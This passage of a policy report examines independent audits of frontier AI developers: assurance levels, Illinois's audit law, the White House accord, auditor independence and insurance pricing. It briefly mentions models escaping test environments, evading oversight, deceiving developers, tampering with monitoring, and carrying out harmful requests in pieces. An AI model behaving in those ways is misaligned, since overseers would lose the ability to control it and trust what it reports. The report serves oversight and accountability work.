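Even a released product is hard to judge by examining only one part. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in pieces when it has tools and a long task. A model with worrying tendencies may be fairly safe behind good controls, but less so if someone loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the developer's models and systems, decision-making and computing hardware together. A large training run uses so much computing time that hardware usage records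 can reveal a model the developer hasn't disclosed to the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of frontier developers. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favorable. An auditor could conclude from an AAL-3 audit, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a developer that advertises "an AAL-2 audit" has not disclosed the result.

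| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; selected documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also sample logs, records of computing use and safety decisions, past incidents, and interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
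| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Every model, including its weights; internal messages about safety; any area of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits, by several separate teams | Completely new ways to cheat; hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

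The costs are loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", according to the paper. But $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, so the developer may object more to giving auditors access than to the cost.

Suppose a developer has a rule that its staff may not use a new model until testers have checked whether it can break out of a sealed environment. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor reads the rule, asks the responsible manager about it, and tests one system. If the manager says everyone follows the rule, the auditor mostly has to accept that.

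In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor looks at the records for a sample of models, repeats some of the tests and asks engineers what happens when a deadline is close. This is much better evidence, but a sample can miss problems. If staff skipped the check for two of 40 internal models and the auditor picks ten at random, there is a 56% chance that the sample includes neither.

At AAL-3, the auditor can follow every major training run and deployment through the company's computing records, so the auditor should find the two models. But this assumes the records are genuine. An AAL-4 auditor assumes the company may be lying and checks the records against the hardware. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty, and think governments might one day need it to check compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

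For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

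An audit's conclusions also go out of date at different speeds. The paper suggests examining slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident should prompt its own review, and software should monitor the product's behaviour continuously. Each conclusion should lapse when the model version or safety settings it depends on change. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, a yearly report on its products would be out of date for most of the year, though one on its decision-making might stay accurate for much longer.

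### The access evaluators get

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators used the same public service as any customer, which falls far short of AAL-2 access. Only a select few got early or privileged access. Evaluators usually tested what a model could do and rarely examined how the company made decisions. The work was one-off and done under a private contract that let the developer influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator could publish. Some developers' system cards did not name the evaluators.

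The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra resembles an AAL-1 audit in its length and some of its access, but covered only biological risks.

Developers have good reason to hesitate, because a thief could take a copy of the weights or a list of security holes from an auditor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, as advisers on company mergers often do when handling a rival's secrets. The developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in production.

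Some disputes over access will remain. If a developer withholds something without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors do. Readers of the audit could then tell whether the auditor looked for hidden models and found none or was not allowed to look.

### Who must be audited in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Its lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

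The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

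Both thresholds leave gaps. A start-up with $100 million in revenue needs no audit, however dangerous its model. A rich company that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computation may also avoid an audit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability because it is more directly linked to risk than computing power is.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This is a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks. It has to cover ten subjects, including the three that an agent's certificate misses:

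- risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including a model getting around oversight;
- protection of unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- review of risk assessments and safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively itself.

Section 10 also requires the company to issue a report with each new model, be honest in its statements about risk, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use (every three months by default). The auditor doesn't have to check the deadline for reporting serious incidents or the protection of whistleblowers, because these are in Sections 15 and 20. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

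"Catastrophic" also has a high threshold, which is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An agent that deletes a $2 million database falls far below this threshold.

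A developer might not have to report a model's escape from a test environment. If nobody is hurt and the damage is well under $1 billion, the escape is reportable only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The auditor would still have to check whether the developer had followed its own framework on internal use.

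### What the auditor and the public get to see

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes in redacted form. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect secrets but could make it harder for another auditor to check the work later.

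The Act doesn't specify how long the audit should take, how many staff the auditor should interview, or whether the auditor should test a model. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still developing for frontier AI. One developer might get a three-week document review and another several months of interviews and repeated tests, and both could probably claim to have complied.

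The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Accounting firms may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

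The lead auditor signs the final report, which has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report also has to name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

| Reader | What they get |
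|---|---|
| Developer | The full report, which it must keep while a model is in use and for five more years |
| State emergency agency and attorney general | A redacted copy |
| Public, including insurers | A summary and a redacted copy, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |

The developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit. Suppose the auditor finds that 300 employees can copy a model's weights, although the framework allows only 50. The developer could reasonably remove details that would help a thief, but it could also be tempted to hide the embarrassing fact that it exceeded the limit.

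State officials can't easily check the unredacted report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to it. Lawmakers exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain some. An attorney general who sued a developer could presumably ask a court for the report.

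### A developer's own framework as the standard

The biggest weakness is that the developer writes most of the standard. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk or minimum level of security. One developer could promise that no more than 50 people will have access to its weights and that testers will check every model before anyone uses it internally, while another could promise "appropriate access controls" and "testing proportionate to risk".

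If the first developer gives a 51st person access, it has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The second could give access to 300 people and argue that this was appropriate. A lawyer who wants to keep the company out of legal trouble would recommend the second framework. The Act thus gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are also much harder to audit.

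Several other provisions reduce the problem. The framework is public, so customers, journalists and insurers can see when one company promises less than another. Developers that make a material change to their framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, a requirement that may become more demanding as those standards improve. The auditor's assessment of internal controls should show whether the people responsible for safety have any real power.

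But the Illinois audit will be better at catching broken commitments than weak ones, because a developer can still describe a weak approach, follow it carefully and get a good report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and to choose their own measures where necessary. They found that leading developers' policies only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, so an audit against those policies alone would leave out risks that matter to customers.

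A developer can comply with a federal standard instead of the Illinois one if Illinois finds the federal standard substantially equivalent and that standard also requires independent audits. According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill would have the government license the organisations that audit frontier developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### The White House deadline

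Six developers may have auditors long before Illinois requires them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that includes outside audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation. The accord had no dates until December, when Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

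By the same day, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for its technical controls. Part of the purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Hugging Face incident involved this kind of access. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for these controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

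The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are definite standards to audit against. They could use the time to study the company and criticise its draft standards, but they might then audit rules they helped to write. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

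Neither Reuters nor Stan names an auditor that any of the six companies has appointed, and the companies have no common standard for choosing one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord is clearly less specific than the Illinois law, which sets conditions for the auditor and lists what the report must contain.

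The choice of auditor has also become political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. A developer could satisfy those critics by hiring a large accounting firm, but the firm might know little about how models misbehave.

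### What an insurer can learn from a developer's audit

One audit of a developer can inform thousands of insurance policies. If 10,000 insured agents run on the same developer's models, a moderate audit costing $1 million comes to $100 per policy, far less than the cost of auditing each agent separately. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, which would give developers a commercial reason to submit to audits.

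An insurer could use such an audit mainly to compare how developers approve changes to their models, how they dealt with past incidents, and whether anyone at each company can delay a release. A developer that took three weeks to act on its last serious fault is more likely to let the next one spread among its customers. The same information would help an insurer that covers the developer itself.

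But the audit won't help an insurer distinguish between two clinics that use the same model, one with a payment control and one without. An auditor who concludes that a developer "substantially complied" with a framework for catastrophic risks also has not measured how often the developer's model makes ordinary mistakes, such as inventing a refund rule. To estimate that rate, the insurer still needs tests of the agent and records of claims.

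The value of a clean audit report depends on how likely the auditor was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose one developer in five has a serious weakness in its control of internal models, which a short audit would find 30% of the time and a deeper audit 70% of the time, with no false alarms. A clean result would lower the chance that the developer has the weakness from 20% to about 15% after the short audit, and to 7% after the deeper one. These percentages are invented, and nobody has yet measured how often audits of frontier developers miss serious problems.

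An insurer can refuse to cover a developer unless it sees the full audit report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. This could give it more information than Illinois officials are entitled to. An insurer that covers only deployers has no contract with the developer and will usually have to rely on the published copy. It should first read the description the Illinois law requires of the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. If the auditor spent three weeks reading documents and interviewed two managers, the insurer should treat the report as AAL-1 at most, however reassuring the summary is.

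## Keeping auditors and certifiers independent

An insurer that relies on someone else's audit needs the auditor both to find problems and to report them. In the previous example, a clean report from the deeper audit cut the chance of a serious weakness from 20% to 7%. If the auditor doesn't report half of what it finds, a clean report cuts the chance only to 14%, which makes the deeper audit about as useful as an honest short one.

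Auditors have a reason to keep quiet about problems when the firm they examine chooses them, pays them and can replace them next year. If an auditor charges $20,000 a year to audit an agent and usually keeps a satisfied client for five years, one harsh report in the first year can cost it $80,000 in later fees. It may lose more if other firms hear that it is strict. The auditor can keep the client without lying, by testing fewer cases, accepting a manager's explanation or calling a serious failure minor.

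### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that four economists ran with the regulator.

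Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the economists estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The economists checked the audits by hiring engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Among plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

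The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had the colleges recheck a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
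- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms were more willing to report violations at plants whose owners had not hired them, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors joining the new system.

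The plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants seem to have improved most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

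The economists made the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, which suggests that accuracy pay helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Rechecks may also have helped, since auditors who had recently had one reported more accurately even at plants under the old system. The economists expected the changes to depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Someone who copies only one of the changes for AI audits should therefore not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

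Gujarat's regulator could also penalize plants, and about a tenth of them had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest AI audit will change little if no insurer, customer or regulator acts on it. Pollution is also easier to recheck than many of the things an AI auditor has to judge, because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney. Competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's access controls are "appropriate".

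### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, although investors rely on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and those securities later lost much of their value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that payment by issuers biased ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of loans). The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency had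 more business at stake. Both findings are consistent with agencies protecting their income, but neither study was a randomised experiment, and bad forecasts of house prices also contributed to the ratings' failure.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This gives an issuer less reason to ask several agencies for an opinion and pay only the most generous one, but the issuer still chooses whom to ask. An AI company could shop for an auditor in the same way. A certifier could discourage this by making applicants name every auditor they approached and submit any preliminary findings.

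### AIUC and the losses it would bear

AIUC's roles range from writing the AIUC-1 standard to selling the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent for AIUC.

AIUC may lose an insurance sale when an agent fails. It could weaken a requirement that many customers fail, use easier attacks in its tests, or hesitate to expel an auditor that brings in a lot of business. Zeltser gives no example of AIUC doing any of these things. He is also concerned about the auditors, who compete for repeat business because the vendor chooses among them. In his view, promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older type of report on a company's security.

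AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on bad certificates because AIUC also insures the agents it certifies. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. But the strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays.

Suppose AIUC certifies an agent as having the payment control when it doesn't, and sells a policy at the lower price. Expected claims in the running example are then $60,000 a year higher than the figure used to set the premium. If AIUC would otherwise lose $20,000 a year in fees and commission from this customer, its incentives are as follows.

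| Share of each loss AIUC pays | AIUC's share of the extra claims | AIUC's yearly result from passing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| One-third | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| 10% | $6,000 | Gains $14,000 |
| None | $0 | Gains $20,000 |

AIUC does not appear to have published what share of claims it pays. The share is probably small, because a company that started with $15 million could hardly cover policies of up to $50 million alone, and traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy. If those insurers pay most of the claims, they have the strongest reason to check AIUC's tests. They could also stop working with AIUC after heavy losses, which would threaten its business, but liability claims can take years to arrive, and AIUC keeps earning fees in the meantime. The insurers could give AIUC a stronger incentive to test carefully by making it repay part of its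 commission when claims exceed an agreed level.

Even if AIUC pays a large share of each claim, it pays nothing when a certified vendor has bought no insurance, when the policy excludes the harm, or for losses above the policy's limit. A customer who wants to rely on the founders' argument should therefore ask whether the vendor has a policy, what it covers, and what share of each claim AIUC pays. AIUC's new partnership with the AICPA could reduce the conflict of interest if the AICPA takes over the standard or the approval of auditors, but a joint badge alone would not.

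### Dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor of a frontier developer also depends on the developer for access to its models, records and staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. By 1 October, OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

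OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

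Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

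Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work. All three deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

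There isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, and it may know of violations it has not described. But even if every dismissal was justified, the way OpenAI handled them could make its remaining staff more cautious with auditors, because engineers who aren't sure which conversations could lead to dismissal will probably say less.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Writing such rules takes little effort, and an auditor could require them before it starts. The law may not protect employees who speak openly to an auditor. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for critical safety risks who report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. It is unclear whether a private auditor counts as an authority, so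 lawmakers could extend the protection to answers that staff give during a required audit.

### Access as leverage

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI continued to work with METR, and in November it also arranged for staff from Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods.

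The access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

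Transluce's six-week assessment with OpenAI shows that an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that opportunity if OpenAI dislikes the first report.

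OpenAI has also tried to shape what outsiders examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors in September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. Auditors should still be free to examine areas outside OpenAI's four.

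The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets out the conditions an independent evaluation should meet. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has serious loopholes. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard does not expressly prohibit control by a competitor of the company under evaluation. He also thinks it cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current report. These loopholes alone do not prove his conclusion that the evaluations are clearly captured, but a job offer could easily be worth more to an individual evaluator than the audit fee is to the organisation.

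The same is true of an offer to buy the whole organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining counts in Goodfire's favour, but evaluators should still have to disclose such talks, since no ordinary audit fee comes close to that sum.

Disclosure can make up for some of these restrictions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes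 the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement. An insurer should treat a refusal as a reason to charge more or ask to see the evidence.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee | The firm shops for a lenient auditor | Higher fees and someone to run the pool | A careless auditor |
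| The insurer hires and pays the auditor | The auditor depends on the firm for income | Audits of applicants who buy elsewhere | Harm the insurer doesn't cover |
| Another auditor rechecks a sample | Skipped or invented tests | Repeated work | Questions of judgement |
| The firm changes auditor every few years | The auditor gets too close to the client | Each new auditor has to learn the system | The firm still chooses the next one |
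| A separate body accredits auditors | Incompetence, or a certifier protecting its own auditors | Fees and delay | Lenient auditors, unless someone checks their work |
| The auditor pays for losses it should have prevented | Carelessness and knowingly false reports | Legal costs and insurance for auditors | Auditors with few assets |

AIUC could quickly start assigning one of its accredited auditors to each vendor and paying the auditor a fixed fee. But this would give AIUC more control over the auditors, so a separate body would be a better choice. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and there may be only a few for frontier developers.

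Honest auditing may also cost more. The fee in the Gujarat experiment was nearly twice what plants had been paying. If the $20,000 fee for auditing an agent rose in the same proportion, it would be $37,500. That is more than the $30,000 a year a firm gains from the payment control, so a full audit would no longer be worthwhile. The insurer could instead pay for a short test of whether the control works.

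An insurer that pays for audits has a direct interest in learning about expensive faults, but it can waste money auditing applicants who then buy elsewhere. If one applicant in three buys a policy, auditing every applicant at $20,000 each costs the insurer $60,000 per policy sold, which is more than the $40,000 expected loss of a deployer with the control. The insurer should therefore quote a price first, send the auditor only after the applicant accepts, and reserve the right to change the price if the result is bad. Competition among insurers could still weaken the audits, because an applicant may choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

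Rechecking one audit in five at full price would add an average of $4,000 to the cost of each $20,000 audit. The rechecker has to test the same version of the agent, with the same tools and permissions. Otherwise, the results could differ for legitimate reasons and make it look as if the first auditor cheated.

An auditor and a rechecker can also get different results by chance. If the auditor finds five failures in 5,000 tests and the rechecker finds nine in another 5,000, chance could easily explain the gap. If the average gap is the same across 20 of the auditor's clients, the totals are 100 and 180, and chance is a very unlikely explanation as long as the tests are independent. Whoever runs the scheme should therefore pool results from many of an auditor's clients before cutting its pay or withdrawing its accreditation.

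Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant and required audit teams to renew their certification every two years. False reports were still common. The next auditor also wanted the plant's business, and the regulator did little with the reports it received. Accreditation by a body independent of AIUC would remove one of AIUC's conflicts of interest, but that body would need results from rechecks to know which auditors to expel.

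The calculation for auditor liability is the same as for AIUC. An auditor with $20,000 a year at stake has to bear at least a third of the extra losses before leniency becomes unprofitable, or about $670,000 of a $2 million loss. A small evaluator could not pay that without insurance, and its insurer would then have to check whether it was careful. Fear of lawsuits might also drive research non-profits out of auditing or make their reports too cautious to be useful. Liability probably suits a large firm checking a specific control better than a non-profit studying a new kind of risk.

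Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the developer may still pay a fee for the audit itself. These rules cost little and prevent the most blatant bargain, in which the developer pays only for a favorable result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors.

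Illinois could move closer to the system that worked in the experiment by having a state agency assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. The agency is already set to charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the Act. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act so that the fee also covers auditors' pay, but the state would not need a new way to collect the money.

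## Turning incidents and test results into a premium

Suppose an independent auditor reports that an airline's refund agent failed five of 5,000 tests. To quote a premium, an insurer has to turn that result into a number of claims per year and a cost per claim. Insurers usually estimate both from past claims, but they have very few claims involving AI agents.

### Records of past failures

Trout and colleagues list what a shared database of AI incidents should contain. For the refund agent, an entry would give the model and its version, the cause of the failure, the people it harmed and the estimated cost, with logs attached. The list leaves out how many tasks the agent had handled, which insurers need to know to set a price. An agent that fails twenty times in two million conversations should cost far less to insure than one that fails twenty times in two thousand.

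Insurers would also like to know about near misses, such as an employee stopping a mistaken $50,000 refund before it goes out. Near misses are probably more common than losses, and they can reveal the same faults. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will report embarrassing ones unless the law requires it.

Public databases are large but contain little of this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, where human editors review submissions, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. As far as Trout and colleagues know, public databases rarely if ever give exact costs. Many entries also have nothing to do with agents. For example, Incident 1697, featured on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns a former California police officer who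 reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

These databases miss failures that never reach the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on three such collections, warns that they are not a complete record of the failures organisations fix privately. The public learned about Replit's deleted database because the user posted about it. A clinic that lost its appointment book the same way might restore a backup and tell nobody. An agent can also fail without anyone noticing, because a wrong fare rule written in fluent English looks much like a correct one.

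Lawsuits are no better a guide to deployers' losses. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. But *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. A copyright suit over how a developer trained its model doesn't help an insurer estimate how often a refund agent will misquote a fare.

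Recorded incidents and court cases also cover different harms. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared incidents with US federal court opinions. About 26% of the incidents were in a category for AI safety problems, failures and limitations, which had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Those failures may still have cost someone money, since many disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion.

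Silent coverage leaves gaps in insurers' own records too. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI isn't among the top 20 in claims data. Allianz Commercial thinks many AI losses are counted in its figures for cyber, directors' liability and product liability, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional liability policies have begun to see such claims.

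Insurers could learn faster by sharing claims data. An insurer that has seen 20 claims knows the claim rate to within about 22% (one standard deviation), while ten such insurers pooling their data would know it to within about 7%. American law already allows this pooling, so Trout and colleagues attribute insurers' reluctance to share to competition. The big cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Insurers should profit less from keeping data on AI agents secret, because records of a model lose their value when everyone replaces it within months.

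### Incidents per use

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count grew about 56% a year, but people also used AI far more in 2025 than in 2023. For Trout and colleagues' market plan, AIUC compared incidents with usage to find out whether AI had become safer per use.

AIUC built indices of incidents and usage, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8, growing roughly 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.3, growing roughly 350% a year. Dividing 3.8 by 19.3 gives 0.2, or about 80% fewer incidents per unit of use than in 2023.

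An insurer should not cut its prices by 80% on this basis. The incident index averages four very different series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database;
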